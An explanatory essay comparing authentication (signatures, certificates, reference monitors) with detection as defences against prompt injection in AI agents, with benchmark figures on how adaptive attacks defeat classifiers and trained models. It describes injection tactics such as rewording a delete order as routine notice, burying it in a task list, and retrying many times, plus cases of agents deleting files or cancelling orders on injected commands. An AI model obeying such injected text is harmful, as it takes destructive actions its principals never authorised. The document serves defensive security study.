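# Marking the trusted or detecting the untrusted in AI safety

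## What is the difference between marking the trusted and detecting the untrusted?

A computer system that takes in material from outside can keep hostile material out in two ways. It can admit only items that carry a mark, which is evidence of the item's source that a program can check, typically a digital signature. Or it can admit everything except what is flagged by a detector, which is a rule, classifier or model that judges an item by its content or behaviour. Web browsers use marks to establish that a bank's site belongs to the bank, while antivirus programs rely mostly on detectors. AI developers face the same choice over the instructions an agent obeys, the results its tools return, the data they train a model on, and the evaluation results others rely on.

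An agent here is a language model that a developer has connected to tools, which are programs it can call to search the web, read mail, run code or delete a file. Its principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it ought to follow, such as its developer, the business that operates it and the person using it. The model receives both its principals' instructions and its tools' output as text, so a stranger who can put text where the agent will read it can phrase that text as an order. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone places hostile instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent acts on them as if a principal had given them.

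### One email, two designs

An accountant uses an agent that has a tool for deleting files, and asks it to summarise the morning's mail. In one message, a stranger has written a few polite lines about a payment, followed by an order to delete everything in the Invoices folder.

If the system relies on a detector, a classifier scores the message before the agent reads it, and the system withholds the message if the score is above some threshold. The classifier will probably catch this message, since an abrupt order to delete files looks like the attacks in its training data. But the stranger can rewrite the order as a routine record-keeping notice that staff must clear out last year's invoices by Friday. If that version scores below the threshold, it reaches the agent, and nothing else stops the agent from using the delete tool.

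If the system relies on marks, the agent may still read and summarise the stranger's email, but the email does not count as an order. A program outside the model checks every request to delete something and lets it through only with a valid mark from the accountant or another principal on a list. The stranger has no such mark, so the blunt version and the dull version fail alike. (This is easier to describe than to build, because the model still reads the text and the text can still sway it.)

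Now suppose the accountant's manager writes from a new phone, without a signature, and asks for the duplicates in the same folder to be deleted. The detector correctly lets the message through. The system that requires marks rejects it, and someone has to phone the manager. How often this happens depends on coverage, which is the share of honest items that carry a valid mark. Coverage is low in ordinary email.

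### What each design needs to know

Positive authentication admits only items that carry a valid mark from a source on an allowlist. It requires a list of trusted sources and a way to check their marks. A detector requires a description of bad content, either as written rules or as examples from which a classifier can learn. Only the defender can change the allowlist, whereas attackers can produce new bad content at any time without warning.

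The two designs differ in how they treat an item that nobody has seen before. CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, a guide for programmers, gives an example. A program can receive the values A to F, of which only A, B and C are harmless. Blocking D, E and F has the same effect today as permitting only A, B and C. If a dangerous value Z that the programmer did not know about turns up later, the blocklist admits it and the allowlist refuses it. Engineers say that the blocklist fails open, meaning that it admits an item about which the system can establish nothing, and that the allowlist fails closed, meaning that it refuses such an item. They use the same terms for breakdowns, such as when a server that a browser needs to consult does not answer.

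The default and the kind of evidence are separate choices, although they usually go together. An engineer can set a mail filter to hold back any mail its classifier flags as unfamiliar. The filter then fails closed, but it also holds back a lot of legitimate mail.

### Where the argument comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists refusing access by default as one of eight design principles, under the name "fail-safe defaults", and credits E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. It reasons that every large system contains some objects that its designers did not consider properly, and every protection mechanism has bugs. When a mechanism works by granting permission, a bug tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains. When it works by excluding people, a bug tends to let in someone who should be kept out,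 which may go unnoticed because nobody attempts that access in normal use. Faults are therefore easier to discover in systems that refuse by default, even when both designs stop equally many attacks.

Another of the eight principles, "complete mediation", holds that a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which an agent lacks if it follows instructions from whatever text it last read.

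Nine years later, Cohen (1984) argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus, which he defined as a program that infects other programs. Suppose such a procedure, D, exists. An attacker can write a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D outputs "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D outputs "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

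This rules out a detector that never errs in either direction, but useful detectors are still possible. Cohen recognised that some scheme can catch any particular virus, although a virus can be written to get past any particular scheme. In Cohen's example, a command refuses to run any program whose first line is 1234567. This stops a virus that begins with that line until its author shortens the line to 123456. The abstract of the journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), states the result more broadly, describing defence as infeasible in large classes of systems. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that defenders should redefine the problem and aim for what works well in practice, even if nothing can work in theory.

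The proof does not carry over to prompt injection, because an email is only text and cannot run the classifier on itself. The email's author can still test it against the classifier, either by getting a copy or by sending variants to see which ones work, which is a practical version of the same trick. The next section looks at measurements of how far repeated attempts get an attacker and how much of a problem a detector's false alarms are when attacks are rare.

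Cohen's paper also considers detectors that watch what a program does instead of reading its code. Somebody then has to define which behaviour is illegitimate. For example, a compiler translates source code into runnable programs. When it compiles a new version of itself, it modifies another program to include a copy of itself. That makes it a virus by Cohen's definition, even though it is doing its job. Similarly, the order to delete everything in the Invoices folder is legitimate from the accountant and an attack from the stranger, even when the wording is identical. A detector that reads only the words must give both orders the same score, however well it reads, because they differ only in who sent them.

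The phrases that most security engineers know, "default permit" and "enumerating badness", come from Marcus Ranum's polemic *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), which lists them first and second. Early network managers practiced default permit when they switched off a few risky incoming services and let everything else through. Each time somebody found a hole in a service they had left on, they had to decide in a hurry what to do. Enumerating badness means listing every known threat. Ranum, who had designed firewalls, compared the 75,000 or more viruses that a typical antivirus package recognized with the 30 or so applications on one machine, and argued for tracking the applications instead. Analysts at the time estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month, and antivirus customers were paying firms to keep up with them.

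Ranum also reported executives' objection that a large company cannot know all the applications it relies on, which he dismissed too quickly with a taunt about chief technology officers who do not know what their technology is doing. Listing the good things works when they are few and rarely change, as with the programs on one machine. Ranum helped to secure a bank's website this way, because the engineers could write down every correctly formed address and divert all other traffic to a locked-down server. Nobody could write such a list for email, where every legitimate message is new. CodePath's guide likewise allows blocklists where the set of good values is open-ended, as with free-form text, which is most of what language models read.

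We can list the people whose emails should count as orders, even though nobody can list the good emails in advance. Each message then needs a mark that ties it to one of those people, and cryptography provides several kinds.

### Hashes, message authentication codes and signatures

The simplest ingredient is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length. *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a sender who computes a hash of a message and keeps or sends the two together. The recipient later computes a hash of the received message and compares it with the original hash. If they match, the recipient can assume that the message has not changed. A cryptographic hash function is also one-way, so nobody can practically work out the input from the value.

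A hash on its own detects accidental changes to a message but not deliberate tampering, because anyone who can change the message can also compute a new hash and replace the old one.

A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that gap with a secret key that the sender and the recipient share. The sender computes the code from the message and the key, and the recipient repeats the calculation to check that the codes match. Someone without the key can alter the message but cannot produce the correct code for the altered version. If only the accountant and the agent hold the key, the agent can also conclude from a correct code that the accountant sent the message. If a third party holds the key too, the agent can no longer tell which of the other two sent it. Using a separate key for each pair solves this, but NIST calculates that 1,000 parties who all communicate with one another would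 need 499,500 keys.

Public-key signatures need far fewer. Each signer has a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a recipient can check the signer's signatures without being able to make them. To sign, the signer's software hashes the message and feeds the hash and the private key into the signing algorithm. To verify, the recipient's software hashes the message it received and feeds that hash, the signature and the public key into the verification algorithm, which returns "valid" or "invalid".

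This is a toy version of RSA, one of the standard signature algorithms. Let the hash of a word be the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet, modulo 33 (the remainder after dividing by 33). The accountant's private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The accountant wants to tell the agent to keep the folder, so the message is KEEP.

- **Signing.** K, E, E and P are letters 11, 5, 5 and 16, which add up to 37 and leave a remainder of 4. The accountant raises 4 to the power of the private key: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16 after division by 33. The signature is 16.
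- **Verifying.** The agent's software raises the signature to the power 3: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4. It hashes KEEP, also gets 4, and accepts.
- **Altering.** An attacker changes the message to WIPE and leaves the signature alone. The signature still gives 4, but the letters of WIPE add up to 53, which leaves 20. The numbers differ, and the software rejects the message.

To forge a signature for WIPE, the attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33. There are only 33 candidates, so the attacker can find the answer, 26, in about a minute by trial and error. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes trying every candidate infeasible. A worse flaw is that the toy hash gives KEEP and PEEK the same value because they have the same letters. The accountant's signature is therefore valid for both words, and the attacker can swap one for the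 other without the private key. Real hash functions have to make such matches infeasible to find. When attacks showed that an older function, SHA-1, was less secure than its users had thought, NIST disallowed it for making new signatures.

### Certificates, expiry dates and revocation

All this assumes that the agent's software has the right public key. An attacker who can pass off a different key as the accountant's can sign anything in the accountant's name. The usual remedy is a certificate, which is a statement that binds a name to a public key and is signed by a certification authority (CA) whose own public key the software already holds. Before the CA issues the certificate, somebody checks who the applicant is and whether the applicant holds the matching private key. The software then verifies the certificate with the CA's key and the message with the key in the certificate. NIST calls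 the correctness of the information in the certificate the "linchpin" of the arrangement, and that correctness depends on the checks made before the CA signed.

It can also become out of date when people change jobs, companies lose domain names, or thieves copy private keys. Certificates therefore carry a start date and an expiry date, and the CA can revoke one before it expires. Any device with a clock can enforce the expiry date, but devices have to be told about a revocation. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, shows how slowly that news spreads.

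In the older method, the CA publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, published one such list on 22 April 2026 with 1,562 entries and gave 1 May as the date of the next. A browser that kept its copy until then could go on accepting a newly revoked certificate for up to nine days. In a newer method, the browser asks the CA about a single certificate when it connects to a website. If no reply comes, the browser can carry on regardless (a "soft fail") or refuse the connection (a "hard fail"). Refusing means that a fault at the CA makes working websites unreachable, so many programs carry on. An attacker positioned between the user and the CA can then block the request, and the browser accepts the revoked certificate.

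A system that accepts only authenticated parties still contains a small detector of the untrusted, the revocation list, which lists bad keys. The system accepts any stolen key that nobody has reported, and often accepts reported ones too.

Web browsers and CAs have responded by relying more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the voluntary body in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree their rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining, and with the support of all four browser makers that voted. It argues that a certificate describes the facts when it is issued and becomes less accurate afterwards, and that revocation depends on several parties acting in time, which they do not reliably do. The first cut, to 200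 days, took effect on 15 March 2026, according to DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*.

APNIC argues that a certificate that lasts 45 days gives attackers much the same opportunity as one that lasts 90, because they exploit a stolen key within minutes. A shorter lifetime does limit how long a stolen key stays useful, but it does very little to protect people who are attacked soon after the theft.

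Short lifetimes also suit some marks better than others. Housley et al. (2024), in *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates*, call revocation pointless for a short-lived certificate used to authenticate a connection, because the certificate expires before news of the revocation could spread. They make an exception for long-lived signatures on documents and code, where revocation helps show when a compromise came to light. A signed dataset or evaluation report is much more like a document than a web connection. People will rely on it long after the signer's certificate has expired, and they will want to know whether it was signed before or after the signer's key was stolen.

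### What a valid signature establishes

Suppose that the email about the Invoices folder does carry a signature, and that it verifies. There are four things the agent's software might like to conclude:

1. A particular source issued the message.
2. Nobody has altered it since.
3. That source had the authority to issue it.
4. What it contains is true, or safe to act on.

A signature establishes only the first two. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists the same two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that it has not changed since. Both depend on the private key having stayed private and on the CA having checked the right person, because the mathematics shows only that somebody with the key signed this text.

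Verifying who sent an order doesn't establish that they were allowed to give it. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary separates the two ideas. To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorise is to grant a principal access. (They used "principal" more widely than writers on AI agents do, for any entity in a computer system that can receive such a grant.) If the signature on the email belongs to a trainee in the payroll office, the email is genuine, but the trainee still isn't authorised to empty the Invoices folder. Someone has to record who may order what, and the software has to check that record. A valid signature also doesn't show that an order is current. If the accountant signed an order last March to empty the folder, the signature is still valid today, and an attacker who kept a copy can send it again. Designers deal with this by putting a date or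 a one-time number inside the signed text, so that the software can recognise an old order.

A mark is even less able to show that a message is true or safe. The finance director, who has the authority, may sign an order to delete the folder in the sincere belief that it holds only duplicates. If it holds the original invoices, the order still passes every check and the invoices are lost. NIST likewise notes that a MAC can detect changes made after someone generated the code, but not errors made before. Detectors try to determine whether the content is safe, usually without knowing who sent it.

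The mistake is easy to make because the cryptography is so strong. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that designers who concentrate on logically unbreakable protections may come to trust the whole system more than it deserves. For example, the director might find the stranger's original email puzzling and forward it to the agent with the question "what is this?" The director's mail program signs the whole message, as it signs everything. The director did send it, nobody altered it on the way, and the director is allowed to give the agent orders, but the signed text includes the stranger's instruction to delete the folder.

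## How well do detectors hold up when attackers adapt?

The director's forwarded email passes every signature check, so keeping the agent from following the stranger's order requires some judgement about the text itself. Any agent that reads outside material relies on such judgement to some extent. Prompt injection is a good test of its reliability, because AI companies and outside researchers attack these defences and publish their success rates. Detectors performed very poorly in a large test published in October 2025. The figures were much better by September 2026, but most come from attacks written for a model other than the one tested.

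### Where the detector sits

A developer can place a separate classifier in front of the agent to withhold suspicious documents, as in the first design for the accountant's mail. The classifier is usually a small language model that the developer has trained further on examples of honest text and known attacks.

The other approach is to train the agent's own model to recognise instructions that came from a web page or an email, and to continue with the user's task without following them. The system withholds nothing, so the agent still reads the stranger's order to empty the Invoices folder. It may mention the order in its summary, but it leaves the folder alone.

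A trained model can compare instructions in a document with the user's request, which a classifier that receives only the document cannot do. If an accountant asks for a summary, a stranger's order in the document to delete files is suspicious however politely it is worded, because deleting files is not part of summarising. But a separate classifier adds a second obstacle, since text that sways the agent's model still has to get past the classifier. When the model is its own detector, text that sways it succeeds unless a check outside the model blocks the resulting action.

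### Twelve defences, October 2025

Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argued that this reveals very little, because a real attacker can study the defence and keep revising the attack until something works. They tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the developer's rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with automated methods that learn from failed attempts, and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. All 12 defences failed, most of them more than 90% of the time.

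Four of the 12 were separate classifiers. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The human competitors produced hundreds of successful attacks across the four, including 123 under the strictest setting.

Spotlighting shows most clearly how much the choice of test matters. It adds special delimiters to the text and instructs the model to use them to tell which parts to trust. The delimiters resemble a mark, but no program checks or enforces them, so the defense still depends on how the model responds to the text. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the human competitors found 265 attacks that worked.

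Models trained to resist prompt injection did no better at the time. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded on the fixed benchmark, but 96% of adaptive attacks succeeded against the model.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to an accountant would lack. The automated attack on the classifiers received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. But the human competitors had only limited information and feedback, and on a selected subset of the tests they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request to expose injected instructions. Keeping its design secret helped a little. Attacks from a program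 that had no information about how MELON worked succeeded 76% of the time, and this rose to 95% when the attacker had that information.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They also did not advise developers to abandon detectors. Detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, which is useful when most attackers are unsophisticated.

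### Misses, false alarms and rare attacks

Many of the attacks that got past the classifiers read like ordinary office business, as the stranger's order does once it is reworded as a notice about clearing out last year's invoices. Real companies often send such notices, so the accountant's firm can't set a threshold that catches the stranger's version without also withholding the real notices that score as high or higher. Nasr and colleagues found that detectors could not flag such attacks without significantly raising their false alarm rate, which was already higher on honest data than that of the other defences.

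If an attacker copies the wording of honest notices exactly, a classifier that reads only the words cannot tell the copies from the originals. It therefore catches the same share of the copies as it wrongly flags of the originals. If the firm tolerates losing 1% of its real notices, it will catch 1% of the copies. Most attackers need some wording that honest senders would not use, which the classifier can detect. But attackers choose their own wording and can make it closer to that of honest notices whenever they like.

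A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. Even a very good one, however, runs into trouble when attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 about intrusion detection systems, which look for break-ins on computer networks, and it carries over directly. Suppose that a company's agents read a million documents a month, that one document in 10,000 contains an injected instruction, and that the classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest documents. (These are made-up figures, and rather flattering ones.)

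- Of the 100 documents with an attack, the classifier flags 99.
- Of the 999,900 honest documents, it flags 9,999.
- The company therefore gets 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. That is just under 1%.

In general, if b is the share of documents that contain an attack, d the share of attacks that the classifier catches and f the share of honest documents that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

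b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Raising d from 99% to 100% gives the company one more real alarm among more than 10,000. Cutting f to 0.1% raises the share of alarms that are real to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, f has to fall to about one honest document in 10,000, the same as the rate of attacks. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to spot intrusions does.

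If employees review the alarms, they will find roughly 100 harmless documents for every attack, and they will probably start approving everything well before the end of the month. If the system discards flagged documents without review, it loses nearly 10,000 harmless ones. The results are worse against an attacker who adapts. If nine in ten attacks get through, which is about how often the automated attack beat the weaker classifiers, the company still has 9,999 false alarms but catches only 10 attacks.

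A model that ignores injected instructions avoids much of this problem. If it mistakes a harmless sentence in an email for a suspicious instruction while writing a summary, the user still gets the summary. But ignoring instructions causes trouble when the user wants the model to act on outside text, such as the payment steps in a supplier's letter. A model can look very secure because it refuses such tasks, so a measure of its resistance to attacks means little without a measure of its usefulness.

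### Training against a stronger attacker

Nasr and colleagues thought the trained defences had failed because they were trained on a fixed collection of attacks. Researchers on image recognition had learned years earlier that such training does not protect against new attacks. Training gave real protection only when the attacks kept improving while the model learned to resist them.

OpenAI has since applied this idea to prompt injection. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company keeps for internal use and trained with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of this type. GPT-Red trains by self-play with a group of defending models on a wide range of simulated tasks. Each task specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail. The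 defenders earn rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so a defender that refuses everything does badly. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

In one comparison, on OpenAI's replica of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers found one in 13%. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its own office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order.

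The training had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of its generation. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, compared with more than 95% against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that the model kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests. This answers the worry about usefulness, though the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

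Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which is unsurprising because it trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI calls an injection "direct" when the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" when the order arrives in outside material such as the stranger's email. Indirect injections are the ones that matter to the accountant, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out that Sol resists them less well.

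Better evidence comes from an outside benchmark of indirect injections. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people try to make leading models take harmful actions such as leaking private data or sending money, built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The first 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and an updated version has 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks. Both draw on attacks that worked across several models. The results below come from the system cards (safety reports that developers publish with their models) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They give the average chance that an attacker succeeds on a single attempt or at least once in 15 attempts.

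| Model | First set, 1 attempt | First set, 15 attempts | Updated set, 1 attempt | Updated set, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 8.5% |

Both companies improved quickly. OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training for GPT-6 Astra, whose 15-attempt figure was less than a third of Sol's. Claude Opus 5's figure was 2.0%. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in a previous Gray Swan test, a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 33.6% within ten. The tests differ, so the exact size of Anthropic's improvement is unclear, but it is plainly large. Cheaper models seem to be catching up. *Anthropic's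 new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

The comparison between companies is rougher than it looks in the table. Anthropic tested its models without its safeguards specific to prompt injection, whereas OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. In about 23% of the runs with Fable 5.1, a separate safety classifier passed the request to the older Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Anthropic found that this made almost no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it made a very large difference on another test, described below.

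### What fifteen attempts reveal

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the 15-attempt column matters more than the single-attempt one. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, all 15 would fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁵, so that column would show 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, the probability that at least one succeeds.

- For Claude Opus 5, p is 0.002, and 1 − 0.998¹⁵ is about 3.0%. Gray Swan measured 2.0%.
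- For GPT-5.6 Sol, p is 0.031, and 1 − 0.969¹⁵ is about 37.6%. Gray Swan measured 20.0%.

Rounding could account for most of the gap for Opus 5, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and predict 2.2%. Rounding cannot explain the gap for Sol.

The likely explanation is that Sol is weak in some scenarios and strong in others. Suppose that each attempt has a 14% chance of success in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate over all scenarios is then 3.1% for one attempt. Within 15 attempts, an attacker breaks a vulnerable scenario about 90% of the time, so the average rises to 19.7%. Both averages are very close to what Gray Swan measured. The real pattern is surely messier, but any mixture of weak and strong scenarios makes the 15-attempt figure lower than it would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, because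 a second success in an already broken scenario doesn't raise the figure.

Fable 5.1's results show such a mixture. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model was operating a computer through its screen, in 0.3% when it was writing code, and in none of the remaining tool-use cases. The 1.0% average therefore fits few users. On this benchmark, a firm whose agent uses websites through the screen faces about four times the average risk, and a firm that uses it only for coding faces less than a third.

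Longer runs of attempts diverge further from independence. At 4.7% per attempt, 100 independent attempts on Opus 4.5 would succeed 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 63%. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts would have passed 99% by the 24th. This partly favors defenders, since some tasks apparently withstand many repeated attempts. It also suggests that attackers who have failed a dozen times would do better to switch to a different task or victim.

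An attacker can try many victims with little effort. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that the email works on. A success rate of 0.2% is an average over many different attacks, so the number of agents that one email compromises could be far from two in a thousand. If all thousand agents run the same model on the same kind of task, a particular email may fail against nearly all of them or succeed against a great many. An attacker who first tests emails on a private copy of the agent will send one that succeeds against many.

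### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

Gray Swan's attacks are hard, but they are already old when anyone uses them to test a new model, and the table shows how quickly that matters. When Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the 15-attempt figure rose from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5 and from 20.0% to 27.0% for Sol. The figures rose because attackers had had a few more months, not because the models had become weaker.

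The attack set also tends to miss weaknesses peculiar to one model, because Gray Swan keeps the attacks that work on many. Models that took part in the competitions usually score worse, because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic excludes them from its comparison. This is a fair way to compare models, but it means the figures describe models that nobody in the competition had yet seriously attacked, and any popular product will eventually face such attacks.

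OpenAI's results show a similar difference between familiar attackers and outside ones. In its own tests with GPT-Red, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, so about 0.21% succeeded. At that rate, even if attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is only 3.1%. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. Differences between the scenarios may explain part of this gap, but training against one attacker, however strong, evidently leaves a model vulnerable to others.

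Anthropic's most worrying figures come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve through practice. An older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, across 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on the same scenarios, and it succeeded at least once in every scenario.

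Anthropic rightly calls this test highly permissive. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios that Gray Swan used for the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's set-up and risks discovery with each failure. But the two versions used the same scenarios and differed only in the attacker, so the 2.68% mostly reflected the first attacker's limits.

The same test shows what a separate detector adds to a trained model. Anthropic runs prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect material from tools before the model acts on it and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction. With the probes on, the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21%. That is a drop of about four-fifths, far better than the classifiers of 2025 achieved. Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, so the probes only delayed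 an attacker who could make 200 attempts and needed just one to succeed.

Fable 5.1 did better, at 56.87% without probes and 12.80% with them. The safety classifier that looks for dangerous hacking requests had diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on a diverted request, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 2,826 may have been easier to resist, since the classifier had already removed whatever looked most like hacking. Even so, a detector for one danger was sending requests to a model that was much worse at resisting another. Anthropic says that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

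The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic combined its probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without those additions, the success rate was 3.7%. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 either, in 110 scenarios, but at the usual 95% confidence level it could still be vulnerable in up to 2.7% of similar scenarios. More importantly, the attacks on Fable 5.1 were not adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense, because Anthropic had developed them against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and then replayed them. The result shows that the combined defence stops attacks not designed to beat it, which are the kind most users will face on most days.

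A fixed set can also miss a whole route into the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation included, but warns that in one respect it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that users paste into the conversation. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists the model's handling of pasted text among the behaviours that need attention. Like the director's forwarded email, pasted text puts a stranger's words inside a principal's own message, where the model has good reason to expect genuine instructions.

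## Can an agent be made to obey only authenticated instructions?

Pasted text can mislead a model because the model has only the text from which to judge whose instruction it is reading. A developer can instead have an ordinary program outside the model check the marks that authenticate instructions. This program can block every action that no principal has authorised, whatever the model has read. But it can't tell whether the principal wanted an authorised action, and attackers can exploit that without forging anything.

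### Why a label in the text is not a mark

Suppose the developer puts the line "FROM THE ACCOUNTANT" above every genuine order. The model reads both orders and emails as text, so the stranger can type the same line in an email. A secret password would be harder to guess, but the model has to read the password to use it, and text that sways the model may also get it to repeat the password. Adding "signature verified" to each order is no better, since anyone can type those words. Spotlighting's delimiters were labels of this kind, and adaptive attacks defeated them.

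*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a software check with written advice to the model. The software wraps each input in a tag that contains a short hash, and it can reject an input with the wrong hash before the model reads it, so this check doesn't depend on the model's behavior. The model also sees the tags, along with advice to distrust whatever comes from tools. That advice works only to the extent that the model follows it, and Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret it differently or comply only in part. A model also has no practical way to recompute a hash while reading, so it can't tell a forged tag from a real one, and the software has to strip out forgeries first.

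Chat services improve on a typed label by inserting special markers between the developer's text and the user's, which outsiders normally can't produce. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026), an independent researcher, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four models to predict whether a passage came from the developer, the user, a retrieved document or memory. The classifiers were right at least 97.5% of the time. Their accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the markers, so they had been relying on the formatting.

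Leong also tested whether models act on claims of authority, by planting forged orders to delete files. GPT-5.5 refused every order that carried labels such as SYSTEM-ROOT and OVERRIDE. In the same session, it carried out 84% of orders that claimed no authority and described the deletion as routine maintenance. It was refusing a style of writing, which an attacker can avoid by leaving out the labels. Eight Anthropic models carried out none of the attacks in a separate test with 14,613 responses, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a deletion order 69% of the time when it was the third item in a dull list of tasks.

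A program between the model and its tools avoids this problem. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, such as "delete" followed by a file path. The program checks the request against keys and permissions that the model never sees, then runs or refuses it. Hostile text can change the model's requests but not the program's rules. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. It protects a tool only if every request to that tool goes through it.

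### Signed prompts that lose permissions as they go

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a check of this kind in detail. The check extends a platform from Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security. An agent rarely acts directly on a user's words. If a user asks for an analysis of quarterly sales, the agent writes smaller instructions for itself, such as one to search a report for revenue figures. Hostile text in the report can influence the agent's next instruction, so Rajagopalan and Rao's design signs every instruction the agent writes for itself.

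Each instruction becomes a record with a text, an identifier, a link to the instruction it came from (its parent), a policy and a signature. The agent's software hashes the first four parts with metadata and signs the result with the agent's private key. An attacker therefore can't reuse the signature on "summarise the mail" with a policy that permits deletion. Each derived instruction also carries the text, identifier and signature of its parent and of the original request, so a record holds at most about three instructions' worth of data, however long the chain grows.

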